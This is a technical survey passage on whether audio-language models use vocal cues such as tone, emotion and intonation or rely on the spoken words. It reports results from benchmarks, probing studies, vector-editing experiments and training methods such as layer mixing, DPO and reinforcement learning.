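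Each question lists both the true answer and the one that the words imply, so the test measures how often a model is right about the voice and how often it follows the false words. Twelve recent models were right 15.3% of the time on average and followed the words 64.3% of the time. Most questions had four options and the gender questions had two, so guessing would score about 27%. The average is lower than that because a model that always follows the words gets every question wrong.

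Models that did well on ordinary tests still did poorly on VoxParadox. Step-Audio-R1, an open model from 2025, scored 54.5% on the voice questions in MMSU, a general benchmark of speech understanding. This was the highest score of the twelve models, but Step-Audio-R1 scored only 17.5% on VoxParadox. GPT-4o Audio fell from 36.6% to 8.6%.

These results could mean that the models can't extract the information from the sound, or that they can but the words override it. To find out which, Pang and colleagues played the clips backwards. Reversed speech is unintelligible but keeps its pitch, loudness and general voice quality. Where the answer depends on order, they reversed it too, so that a rise in pitch became a fall.

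| Model | Right about the voice, normal | Followed the false words, normal | Right about the voice, reversed | Chose the false answer, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio (2024) | 8.6% | 81.6% | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Kimi-Audio (2025) | 19.0% | 69.6% | 41.2% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 24.7% | 60.5% | 39.9% | 21.0% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (2025) | 17.4% | 68.5% | 38.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 14.9% | 70.3% | 35.0% | 23.4% |
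| Audio Flamingo 2 (2025) | 30.9% | 29.8% | 33.6% | 30.1% |

Without the words, the models chose the false answer about as often as chance, and all six became more accurate about the voice. GPT-4o Audio, which had followed the words most, improved the most and scored highest. Its 8.6% on normal clips therefore mostly reflects how it weighs words against voice, rather than what it can detect. Even so, its 43.9% without the words is only about 16 points above chance, so the words were not the only problem. The next section covers Pang and colleagues' search for the missing cues inside the models.

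The averages also hide large differences between tasks. When several voices insisted that only one person was speaking, Step-Audio-R1 still counted the speakers correctly 93.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 92.5%. The other ten models scored between 0% and 54%. Kimi-Audio was right about emotion in 79.0% of clips, while nine of the others scored 6% or less. On intonation, the task closest to detecting the rise in "Late sixties?", GPT-4o Audio and Qwen2-Audio each scored 0.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 19.0%. The best score was 38.5%, from Audio Flamingo 2. For a developer who needs one particular cue, a model's score on that cue is a better guide than its overall score.

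As a check on the labels, human listeners judged a sample of 200 clips and identified the true quality of the voice 80.9% of the time. Every listener recognised the speaker's gender, but only 61.1% of answers were right for age, 60.9% for emotion and 56.2% for intonation. The synthetic voices didn't always convey what the researchers intended, so a perfect score is the wrong standard for a model on those three tasks. Humans still did far better than nearly all the models.

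VoxParadox also differs from ordinary speech because it deliberately makes the words contradict the voice. People rarely announce their own pitch, and a caller who says "at my age, you learn to be patient" is usually telling the truth. In everyday speech, the words are often better evidence of someone's age or gender than the voice, so relying on them is sensible even though it lowers a model's score on VoxParadox. Relying on the words does harm when the voice carries the meaning, as when a caller says "I'm fine" in a breaking voice. Pang and colleagues recommend reporting VoxParadox scores alongside results on natural speech.

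### Same words, different delivery

The remaining way to stop a model from passing a test on the words alone is to use counterfactual pairs, two recordings with the same words but different delivery. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, used such pairs to audit audio-language models that act as judges. Developers of voice assistants increasingly use these models to decide which of two spoken replies is better, because human listeners are slow and expensive. A judge that relies on the words will reward assistants for ignoring the caller's tone.

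Suppose an automated interviewer has two possible replies to the witnesses at the start of this report: "Thank you, I've noted that" and "Take your time. Would you like to think about it?" The first suits the witness who answered at once, and the second suits the one who hesitated. Both witnesses said the same words, so a model that ignores the voice picks the same reply for both and is right for only one of them. Over a set of such pairs it scores exactly 50%, whichever replies it picks.

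Miller and colleagues built two sets of items:

- The single-turn set has 189 sentences, each spoken in two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness. Each version has a reply written to suit it.
- The multi-turn set has 500 pairs of longer conversations, in which the user becomes frustrated or sad at different points. In one pair, a user asks for a cheap seafood restaurant, the assistant finds none, and they move on to a hotel, where the assistant is vague about how clean the bathrooms are. The user sounds frazzled from the failed restaurant search onwards in one version and only at the very end in the other. One reply apologises for the restaurant and the other for the vague answer about the bathrooms.

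The judges performed two tasks. In the pairwise task, the judge receives one recording and both replies and picks the reply that fits, as it would in normal use. In the matching task, it receives both recordings and both replies and has to pair them up. Guessing scores 50% in either task. Matching is easier in one respect, because the judge can compare the two deliveries directly. It can't do that in normal use, where it receives only the caller's actual delivery.

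The table gives the results when the prompt told the judge to focus on tone of voice in single turns and on the moment the emotion changed in longer conversations.

| Judge | Single turn, pairwise | Single turn, matching | Multi-turn, pairwise | Multi-turn, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
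| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 60.1% | 86.0% | 54.5% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 59.0% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 62.0% |
| Nova 2 Pro, Amazon (2025) | 58.4% | 53.6% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Voxtral Small, Mistral (2025) | 53.2% | 54.0% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |

The Gemini models could clearly tell the two deliveries apart when they received both, but they lost most of that ability when they received only one. Without the instruction to focus on tone, even Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.2% on single turns in the pairwise task. The other judges scored close to 50% in almost every condition. These scores don't show how well newer models, such as Gemini 3.8 Live, would do.

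### Where a judgment breaks down

A judge that picks the wrong reply may have misread the emotion, or identified it correctly but misjudged which reply suits it. Miller and colleagues separated these errors by asking the model three probe questions about the same items.

- The perception probe plays the recording and asks which of two emotions the speaker expresses.
- The mapping probe gives the judge the transcript with the correct emotion written next to it and asks which reply fits.
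- The judgment probe is the ordinary pairwise task.

They also tried a two-step method in which the judge first named the emotion from the recording, then chose a reply based on the transcript and its own written guess. The results below are for single turns, with the instruction to focus on tone.

| Judge | Names the emotion | Picks the reply, emotion given in writing | Picks the reply from the recording | Picks the reply after writing down its own guess |
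|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 94.3% | 60.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.2% | 96.6% | 58.7% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.5% | 96.6% | 65.3% | 74.3% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio (2025) | 70.3% | 80.7% | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 92.6% | 53.8% | 56.1% |

All five judges could usually identify which reply suits an angry person and which suits a sad one. GPT-4o's main difficulty was naming the emotion, and writing down its guess, which was often wrong, barely helped. The Gemini models and DeSTA2.5-Audio, an open research model, named the emotion fairly well but made little use of it when choosing a reply. Among items where it had passed both other probes, Gemini 3 Pro failed the pairwise task on 26%. DeSTA2.5-Audio failed on 51%, about the rate expected from guessing.

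The detour raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 18 points without new information or extra training. It resembles the design that puts a transcript and a label in the prompt, with the same model supplying the label. This makes it an easy fix for a judge with good perception, although it has the usual drawback of labels.

In the longer conversations, Gemini 3 Pro named the emotion of individual turns correctly 88.9% of the time, but it chose the right reply only 70.3% of the time, even when it received every emotion in writing. It often failed to work out which of the assistant's mistakes had caused the frustration, which is more a problem of reasoning about the conversation than of using the voice. Low pairwise scores on these items therefore can't be attributed to the audio alone.

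### What human listeners make of the same clips

The labels in these audits come from how the test items were made. If the researchers told a speech generator to sound angry, the reply written for anger counts as correct. Judging by human listeners' responses, these labels were more reliable in one of the two sets than in the other.

On single turns, eight listeners had a median accuracy of 63% in the pairwise task, with individual scores from 54% to 100%. The listener who scored 100% was an author of the paper, and the other seven, all students, had a median of 62%. The labels are therefore a weak guide to how one of these clips sounds on its own. Gemini 3 Pro scored 65.3%, about the same as a typical listener, so its errors don't show that it was worse than people at using the voice.

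Gemini 3 Pro matched 91% of the pairs, though, so the labels aren't arbitrary. The two recordings must differ in the intended direction, even when neither makes the emotion obvious by itself. The human listeners did only the pairwise task, so it is unknown whether they would also improve with both recordings.

On the longer conversations, five listeners scored between 87.5% and 93.9%. Since people can recover the labels from the recordings this consistently, the labels are reliable and the best judge's 54.5% is a real failure. The listeners had a written transcript to follow, but giving transcripts to five of the judges made little difference.

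All the users in these audits had synthetic voices. Miller and colleagues repeated the single-turn probes with human recordings of the same sentences, and each judge showed nearly the same mix of failures, so the pattern is unlikely to come from the speech generator. The check is limited because the actors' emotions were often ambiguous, which is why the team had replaced the human recordings with synthetic ones.

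### Comparing recordings of real people

*ParaPairAudioBench* (Jeon, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,175 pairs of clips from existing collections of human speech instead of generated speech. The judge receives both clips and an instruction, such as "whispering" or stress on a particular word, and decides which clip fits better or whether they are tied. The pairs cover style, speaking rate, emphasis, age and gender.

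Human raters averaged 79.2% on a sample of 250 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 61.5% on the full set, Kimi-Audio 50.2%, GPT-4o Audio 46.4% and Qwen2.5-Omni 44.0%. Guessing would average about 37%. Models came closest to people on speaking rate, where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.9% and the raters 91.0%. Gemini slightly outscored the raters on age, 56.5% to 52.7%, because people find age hard to judge from a voice. The widest gaps were in style and emphasis.

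Most of those gaps came from ties. When one clip fitted the requested style better, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it 79.0% of the time, not far below the raters' 86.0%. When both clips fitted equally well or equally badly, it marked them as tied only 18.0% of the time, against 85.3% for the raters. GPT-4o Audio did so 3.8% of the time. This matters to a developer comparing two versions of a voice assistant, because a judge that almost never declares a tie will report a winner even when there is no difference.

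Jeon and colleagues also compared pairs with identical words to pairs with different words. On style, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% when the words were identical and 36.6% when they differed, while human raters scored about 86% and 85%. They concluded that Gemini relied heavily on the words, but ties weaken that conclusion. SpeechJudge, an open model trained to compare the naturalness of speech, got only 1.7% of the style ties right but 65.6% of the style pairs with identical words, so most of the identical-word pairs must have had a clear winner. The pairs with different words must therefore have contained more than their share of ties, which the models almost always got wrong. Ties thus explain part of the 47-point drop, and the words can explain only the rest.

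For emphasis, Gemini 2.5 Flash instead did worse when the two clips had identical words (43.5%) than when they had different ones (56.4%). Jeon and colleagues suggest that different sentences add contrasts in rhythm and melody that help the model, while identical sentences differ only in a small change on one word. Emphasis can change the point of a sentence, as in "*I* didn't take it" and "I didn't *take* it", so this weakness could affect the model's replies as well as its judgments.

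The order of the clips also affected the results. SpeechJudge's accuracy was 29.4 points higher when the right answer came second. In the audits by Miller and colleagues, DeSTA2.5-Audio chose the first of two replies 89.4% of the time in long conversations. Running each comparison in both orders, as Jeon and colleagues did, easily reveals this bias.

### Closer to ordinary conversation

All the tests so far use short clips or conversations written for the purpose. *Benchmarking Contextual and Paralinguistic Reasoning in Speech-LLMs* (Wang, Sailor and colleagues, 2025) used 947 recordings of emotional speech from outside the laboratory, each 10 to 60 seconds long. Annotators wrote 2,747 questions about them for a benchmark called CP-Bench. Some questions concern only the content, some ask directly about emotion, gender or the number of speakers, and some are meant to require both the words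 and the voice. Another language model scored the answers out of 100.

Wang and colleagues also tested two systems in which a text model worked only from a Whisper transcript. On the questions meant to require both words and voice, the better of the two scored 56.2 for long clips and 64.4 for short ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the recordings, scored 61.8 and 64.2, and GPT-4o scored 67.5 and 68.7. The 64.4 slightly overstates the transcript system's performance, because the average gives full weight to a category with only 13 questions. Both transcript systems still scored higher than Qwen2-Audio, which had the sound, though the weaker one did so by less than a point.

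Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that speech models make poor use of audio, but it could also mean that the questions give away the answer. One of their examples of a question that needs the tone of voice is "Why was the speaker happy?" This already states the speaker's emotion, so the transcript may be enough to work out the reason. Natural speech makes it harder to stop models from relying on the words alone, because people choose words that fit their mood.

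On direct questions about the voice, the transcript systems fell to between 33 and 46, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 60.3 and 66.3. GPT-4o scored only about 30, but Wang and colleagues used it through a Microsoft service whose content filter blocked questions about the speaker, so its score reflects the filtering policy and is not evidence of what the model could detect.

A voice assistant has to reply suitably to a vocal cue as well as recognise it. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,001 spoken requests, each in English and Chinese. Some tell the assistant how to speak, for example to begin happily and end sadly. Others place it in a situation, such as a conversation with a worried colleague, where it must infer the right tone from the user's voice. In these situations, misread vocal cues accounted for 43.3% of the errors.

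Liu and colleagues scored the replies with Gemini 3 Pro, which picked the fitting reply only 65.3% of the time in the audits. Their scoring task was different, though, because the model received a transcript of the request and a written note of the cue in it, so it didn't have to detect the user's emotion. This resembles the mapping probe, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.6%. It still had to judge the tone of the replies by ear, which the audits didn't test.

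Training a judge for the task may also improve its judgments. *ParaS2S*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes a judge that scores both the content and the speaking style of a reply. It works in several stages because audio-language models that judge in a single step tend to report styles that aren't there. Its scores correlate well with human preferences, but those preferences depend on a reply's wording as well as its tone. Finding out whether the judge's choice changes when only the user's voice does would still take a counterfactual audit.

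## Cues the model encodes but does not use

A model encodes a cue if its internal vectors hold enough information to identify the cue. It uses the cue if changing only the cue changes the answer. For the second witness, the model may encode the rise on "sixties" without using it, and so reply exactly as it would to the first witness.

A developer needs to know whether the model fails to encode a cue or fails to use it. If a rise in pitch never reaches the language model, the encoder or the projector needs work. If it arrives and has no effect, a better encoder won't help. Counterfactual pairs test whether a model uses a cue, but testing whether it encodes one requires access to its vectors, so the evidence below comes mostly from open models released in 2024 and 2025.

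### How a linear probe works

Researchers test encoding with a linear probe. They play the model many recordings with known labels, such as "whispered" or "happy", save the vectors from one layer, and average each recording's vectors over time. This leaves one vector h per recording. For each label, the probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and computes

score = w · h + b

which means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding everything up. The label with the highest score is the probe's guess. Researchers then count how often the probe is right on recordings it wasn't trained on, preferably from new speakers.

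A high probe score shows that a layer encodes the information in a simple form, but the probe learns its own weights, and the language model may respond to something else. Suppose a layer's vector had only two numbers, one that depended on the words and one that depended on the final pitch. A probe for pitch would learn to use the second number and would score close to 100%. If the next layer multiplied that number by zero, pitch could never affect the answer, but the probe's score would stay the same.

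A low score is also ambiguous, because a linear probe's weighted sum may miss information that a more complex calculation would find, and averaging over time can erase a pattern such as a rise in pitch at the end of an utterance. Researchers can check for the first problem by replacing the linear probe with a small neural network.

A probe's accuracy sometimes needs to be compared with results from an untrained network rather than with guessing, because even an untrained network preserves much of the sound. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, therefore also ran their probes on randomly initialised copies of each encoder. On recordings of questions and statements with matching words, probes on the vectors passed to the language model were right 71% to 81% of the time in four audio-language models. This was 19 to 26 points better than with the untrained copies, so training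 had made the intonation easier to read.

### Seven styles, the same words

*Heard but Not Heeded* (September 2026) used recordings from Expresso, a collection in which speakers read the same sentences in different styles. It covered four speakers and seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. The researchers trained each probe on three speakers and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until every speaker had been the test speaker.

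The study examined Whisper's encoder on its own and three models that produce answers, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma, a 2026 model that can also clone voices. Probe accuracy in the late encoder layers peaked at about 82% to 85% for all four, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The table shows results for the three answering models from the encoder through to their own descriptions of the tone. Chroma has no separate projector.

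| Where the researchers measured style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, best late encoder layer | 82.0% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Probe, after the projector | 78.5% | 81.3% | – |
| Probe, last layer tested | 78.7% | 73.6% | 59.5% |
| The model's own description | 19.7% | 53.7% | 22.6% |

A linear probe read style more accurately from Qwen2-Audio's last layer than from Qwen2.5-Omni's, yet Qwen2-Audio described the style correctly far less often. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe at any of the 19 layers the researchers checked, so the linear probe probably missed little of the style information.

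Whisper's encoder retains information about speaking style, even though it was built for transcription. The researchers compared its vectors for the same sentences spoken in different styles, using a similarity index that runs from 0 to 1, and found values between 0.92 and 1.00 in every layer. The probe could still tell the styles apart because small differences are enough if they always point in the same direction.

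The researchers asked the models to report what the person was saying and briefly describe the tone, giving examples such as "happy", "whispering" and "confused". Software then classified each reply by the first keyword on its list that the reply contained.

| Style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 1.0% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Default | 54.2% | 66.6% | 28.6% |
| Enunciated | 46.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% |
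| Happy | 13.6% | 44.0% | 19.4% |
| Laughing | 17.4% | 85.1% | 51.2% |
| Sad | 3.8% | 30.4% | 1.7% |
| Whispered | 1.2% | 93.9% | 14.8% |

Part of the gap between the probe and the models' answers comes from this scoring. The probe had labelled examples and chose from seven options, while the models answered in their own words. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which counted as wrong although it fits a slow, quiet voice. "Happy" also came before "laughing" on the list, so "a happy, laughing voice" would have counted as happy.

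Vocabulary can't explain Qwen2-Audio's 1.2% score on whispering, because the prompt included the word. Its better scores on default and enunciated speech may not reflect use of the voice. The keyword list had no entry for "enunciated", so "neutral" presumably counted as correct for both styles, and a model that often answers "neutral" would score well on them regardless of the audio.

None of the three models scored above 6% on confused speech, the style closest to the second witness's hesitant answer, even though "confused" was one of the examples in the prompt. Without human ratings of the same clips, it is hard to know how much of this is due to the models and how much to the way the speakers acted confusion.

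Chroma described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including the whispered and laughing versions, and Qwen2-Audio called it angry or disgusted in six. Qwen2.5-Omni's description changed with the style. On sentences that name an emotion, such as "I am really, really happy", all three models gave one answer regardless of style.

### The leakage ratio

*Heard but Not Heeded* sums up this dependence on the words in a single number, the leakage ratio. It uses normalised mutual information (NMI), which rescales the mutual information from the first section so that 0 means two things are unrelated and 1 means each determines the other:

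leakage ratio = NMI(prediction, text) ÷ [NMI(prediction, text) + NMI(prediction, style)]

The prediction is the tone the model names, the text is the sentence spoken, and the style is how the speaker said it. A ratio near 1 means the predictions follow the text, and a ratio near 0 means they follow the style.

An invented set of 100 clips has 25 for each combination of cheerful or gloomy words and a cheerful or gloomy voice. When words and voice agree, the model always names the mood they share. When they conflict, it follows the words in 20 of the 25 clips for each combination. It therefore answers "cheerful" for 45 of the 50 clips with cheerful words and 5 of the 50 with gloomy words. Grouped by voice, it answers "cheerful" for 30 of the 50 clips with a cheerful voice and 20 of the 50 with a gloomy voice.

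Without the clip, the answer has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing only the words reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the words provide 0.53 bits of information about the answer. Knowing only the voice reduces it to 0.97 bits, so the voice provides 0.03. The words and the voice also have one bit of uncertainty each in this example, so normalising changes nothing, and the ratio is 0.53 ÷ (0.53 + 0.03), or 95%. This ratio is not the share of answers that the words decide, since the answer matched the words in 80% of the conflicts.

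| Measure | Qwen2-Audio | Chroma | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage ratio | 97.7% | 84.4% | 27.2% |
| Leakage ratio, sentences grouped into seven clusters | 78.7% | 31.8% | 2.0% |
| Sentences with the same predicted tone in all seven styles | 30.5% | 19.9% | 0.6% |

The researchers warn against reading the ratios as absolute values. There are only seven styles but many sentences, each with only a few clips, so even random answers look somewhat tied to the sentence. This pushes every model's ratio towards 1. To check, they grouped the sentences into seven clusters by vocabulary and recalculated. All three ratios fell, and the order of the models stayed the same.

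The check changes the result for Chroma. The paper classes it as driven by content, but with sentences grouped into clusters, its predictions carried more information about the style than about the sentence. Clustering has the opposite bias, because sentences with similar vocabulary can express different moods, so it probably understates the influence of the words. Chroma lies somewhere between the two figures. The contrast between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni holds with either method.

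### Losses before the language model

Pang and colleagues probed Audio Flamingo 3 with the VoxParadox clips, in which the words make a false claim about the voice. They took vectors from every second layer and trained a small network on them for each of the ten tasks. Linear probes and deeper networks gave nearly the same results. The probes did much better than the model's own answers, which suggests that the model encodes these cues but fails to use them. Information about who was speaking even became easier to read deeper in the language model, while the answers stayed poor.

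Pang and colleagues also found that, for comparisons of pitch, loudness, speed and vocal range, probes did better on the encoder's early or middle layers than on its final layer, which is normally the only one that feeds the language model. Accuracy often dropped again between the encoder and the language model. They found the same pattern in natural speech, with 2,000 examples per task. Probe accuracy also fell with depth in HuBERT, an encoder trained on sound without transcripts, so transcription training can't be the only cause.

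*Heard but Not Heeded* reaches a different conclusion about the projector. Probe accuracy fell there by about 3.5 points in Qwen2-Audio and 4 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, which the paper describes as rearranging the information without removing it. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (2026) reports that probe accuracy on acoustic tasks other than transcription consistently rises from encoder to projector. Peng and Nuchged found emotion and intonation still readable after the projector in three of their four models. In the fourth, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, intonation survived, but emotion had already faded in the encoder.

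The choice of cue may account for much of the difference. Whispering and laughing change the sound throughout a clip, so they survive averaging over time. In several VoxParadox tasks, the model must instead give the order of a low, a medium and a high version of the same sentence. Averaging over the whole clip preserves that order only if the network has already encoded each moment's position in the vectors. A projector could disrupt this position information while still passing on the pitch at every moment.

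The number of clips also matters. VoxParadox has 200 per task, while the Expresso collection supplied more than 10,000. Qwen2-Audio's projector more than triples the length of each vector, and a probe trained on a few long vectors can easily fit chance patterns. Too few clips can't be the whole explanation, because the drop also appeared with 2,000 natural clips.

For Qwen2-Audio's single linear layer, the mathematics limits what a drop can mean:

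y = Wx + b

Unless W maps some directions to zero, x can be recovered from y, so any weighted sum of the numbers in x is also a weighted sum of the numbers in y. A linear probe with unlimited data would then do equally well on x and y. A lower score after such a projector means that the information has become harder to learn from a limited set of clips, which might also make it harder for the language model to use. A projector with several layers, like Qwen2.5-Omni's, can discard information.

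The evidence therefore suggests that projectors pass on strong cues that last the whole clip. It is less clear whether they pass on fine comparisons within a clip, and a rise in pitch on one word is more like these.

### Changing the vectors directly

A probe can't show whether the language model responds to the information it finds, but an experiment that alters the vectors can. Peng and Nuchged first measured how much of each cue the models used, by comparing three conditions. The model received the transcript alone (the baseline), the recording, or the transcript with the delivery described in writing (the reference). The share of the available gain that the recording achieved is

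recovery = (recording − baseline) ÷ (reference − baseline)

If a model identifies 20% of the questions from the transcript, 44% from the recording and 100% when the text names the intonation, the recovery is 24 of a possible 80 percentage points, or 30%.

Recovery on telling questions from statements by intonation, the case closest to "Late sixties?", was 36% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 31% for Phi-4-multimodal, 30% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 0% for DeSTA2.5-Audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" for every clip unless the text named the intonation, although a linear probe on one of its late layers separated questions from statements perfectly. The other three models had less information about intonation to use, with probes finding between 0.23 and 0.41 bits out of 1.

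Across questions and two collections of emotional speech, seven of eleven combinations of model and task showed the same pattern, in which the cue could be read from the model but its answers only partly reflected it. Audio Flamingo 3 was an exception on one of the emotion collections, with a recovery of 92%, but its recovery on the other was only 43%.

Peng and Nuchged then edited the vectors. They averaged a late layer's vectors over angry clips and over neutral clips, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction d. When the model was about to answer a new clip, they added a multiple of it:

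h(new) = h + α × d

With no edit, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 36.6% of the angry clips in one collection, and with α = 2 it recognised all of them. The edit moved the answers in the expected direction in all 18 combinations tested, so the language model's output depends on the part of the vector that encodes the emotion. But a strong enough edit also made the model label some neutral clips "angry", so the edit biases the model towards one answer in general and doesn't restore its ability to tell the clips apart.

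In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) paired recordings with a false written claim about the speaker's emotion or gender and gave both to Qwen2-Audio. A probe identified gender with 100% accuracy from the thirteenth encoder layer onwards and again after the projector, but they estimate that the text influenced the model's answer about 18 times as much as the sound.

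Multiplying the audio vectors by five did not stop the model from following the text, and its accuracy on items it could normally answer fell from 100% to 10%. Weakening the text's influence, by blocking each new word from drawing on the false claim in the model's middle layers, worked better. When the model described the speaker freely, this reduced the share of descriptions that repeated the claim from 100% to 37.5% for emotion and 43.3% for gender. Accuracy rose when the claim was true, from 76.7% to 90.0% for emotion, so the edit had not simply damaged the model.

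Blocking only the final answer position in a multiple-choice question had no effect, because the claim had already spread into the vectors for the question and the options. This may be why instructions to focus on the voice often help so little. The experiment used only one model and a few items. The edit also weakens a written claim whether it is true or false, and a live system would often need to rely on the text.

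### A repair at the projector that failed

If the cue reaches the language model but goes unused, making it easier to read at the projector should not help much. *Heard but Not Heeded* tests this by freezing all of Qwen2-Audio except the projector and attaching two classifiers to it during training. One rewarded the projector for making the style easy to identify. The other tried to identify the sentence, and a reversed training signal pushed the projector to make that harder.

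The style classifier reached 93.3%, but the accuracy of the model's own descriptions fell from 19.7% to 18.0%. Accuracy on laughing fell from 17.4% to 0.4%, and the leakage ratio barely moved, from 97.7% to 97.9%. The researchers conclude that style and content share the same dimensions, so no linear projector can separate them. A simpler explanation may be that the language model stayed frozen and nothing in the training required its answers to reflect the style.

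### Mixing layers and training preferences

Pang and colleagues changed both sides of the interface between the encoder and the language model. The encoder's middle layers held more information about pitch and loudness than its last layer, so the team first added vectors from two earlier layers to the language model's usual input. Without further training of the language model, this raised Audio Flamingo 3's VoxParadox score only from 17.4% to 19.8%.

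Their full method, the Prompt-Conditioned Layer Mixer, chooses layers according to the question. A small text model reads the question and assigns a weight to each of five encoder layers (5, 15, 25, 30 and the last), with the weights adding up to 1. Each layer has its own projector, and the language model receives the weighted sum:

Z = α₁Z₁ + α₂Z₂ + ... + α₅Z₅

The mixer can give more weight to the middle layers for a question about pitch and to the last for a question about content. Pang and colleagues trained the projectors and the mixer first, then the language model, on about 1.27 million examples.

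They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each of the 20,000 pairs contained the correct option and a randomly chosen wrong one. DPO raises the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, compared with a frozen copy of the model. If the frozen copy gives the right answer a probability of 20% and the wrong one 60%, and the trained model gives them 50% and 30%, the difference in log-probability has grown by ln(50/30) − ln(20/60), or 1.61.

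The table includes versions trained on the same data without the mixer, to separate the mixer's effect from that of the data. MMSU is the general speech understanding benchmark from the last section.

| Version | VoxParadox | MMSU, voice questions | MMSU, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3, original | 17.4% | 37.7% | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuned, no mixer | 34.8% | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuned and DPO, no mixer | 40.3% | 45.6% | 47.1% |
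| Mixer | 60.0% | 54.1% | 50.0% |
| Mixer and DPO | 65.2% | 54.8% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio, original | 14.9% | 34.4% | 50.8% |
| Fine-tuned, no mixer | 45.7% | 49.4% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned and DPO, no mixer | 44.5% | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Mixer | 68.7% | 65.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixer and DPO | 72.3% | 63.3% | 55.4% |

The mixer raised VoxParadox scores by 23 to 25 points over the training data alone. DPO added about 4 to 5 points on top of the mixer, but made Qwen2-Audio slightly worse without it. Together, the two changes cut the share of answers that followed the false words from 68.5% to 22.6% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 70.3% to 16.0% for Qwen2-Audio.

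The gains were smaller on MMSU's voice questions, which weren't written to mislead, at 17 points for Audio Flamingo 3 and 29 for Qwen2-Audio. Results on VoxParadox overstate the method's benefit because Pang and colleagues made many of their training questions by the same procedures as the test, such as shifting the pitch of a clip and asking for the order, although they applied them to natural recordings. Qwen2-Audio reached 100% on pitch comparison, but on intonation it rose only from 0.5% to 27.5%.

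Pang and colleagues describe the loss in general speech understanding as small, since overall MMSU scores hardly fell or even rose. But the overall score includes the voice questions, so gains on those can hide losses elsewhere. Audio Flamingo 3 gained 17 points on the voice questions but lost 0.8 points overall, so it must have got worse at the rest. Qwen2-Audio gained 28.9 points on the voice questions and 4.6 overall. If every question counts equally, its score on the other questions also fell, unless voice questions make up less than about 16% of the benchmark.

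### Training on emotion labels

A repair that takes less compute is to train a model to classify emotion and see whether its conversation changes too. In *Subliminal Prosody Learning*, Koduru, Alharthi and colleagues did this by adding small trainable components to a few layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and the 4-billion-parameter MOSS-Audio, leaving the rest of each model frozen.

Emotion became easier to decode even from the frozen layers, because each layer passes its output to the next. Probe accuracy in those layers rose by an average of 32.0 points in Qwen2.5-Omni, 22.0 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 13.6 in MOSS-Audio. The training also improved emotion classification by up to 23.4 points on data unlike the training set.

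Only Qwen2.5-Omni's replies became significantly more sensitive to the speaker's emotion. They changed most for happy speech, less for sad speech and hardly at all for neutral speech, which suggests that the model had not just become wordier. It had received no training in empathetic replies. Koduru and colleagues suggest that probe gains have to pass a threshold before behaviour changes, but with only three models, a threshold effect is hard to distinguish from other differences between them. Qwen2.5-Omni was already the model whose descriptions followed the voice in *Heard but Not Heeded*, so it may have needed less change for its replies to do the same.

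Audio Flamingo 3 gained 22 points on a probe with no significant change in its replies, so developers can't assume that a better probe score will change how a model responds. The emotion scores also don't show whether the training made the models worse at other speech tasks.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains the model's replies directly by rewarding those that suit the speaker's tone. It doesn't need a reference reply for every recording, which helps because few datasets pair emotional speech with suitable replies.

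*Aligning Paralinguistic Understanding and Generation in Speech LLMs via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes PALLM, a model built at Meta on top of Llama 4 Scout. In a first, supervised stage of training, PALLM learned from given answers to label recordings as positive, neutral or negative. It also learned to imitate replies that a text model had written from the transcript and the true emotion.

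In the second stage, the model made four attempts at each recording, each time writing out its reasoning and then either labelling the recording or replying to it. Each attempt earned +1 or −1, with a simple rule checking the labels and a language model judging the replies. The training method, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average of the four. If one attempt succeeds, the average is −0.5, so the successful attempt is 1.5 above average and the others are 0.5 below. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely.

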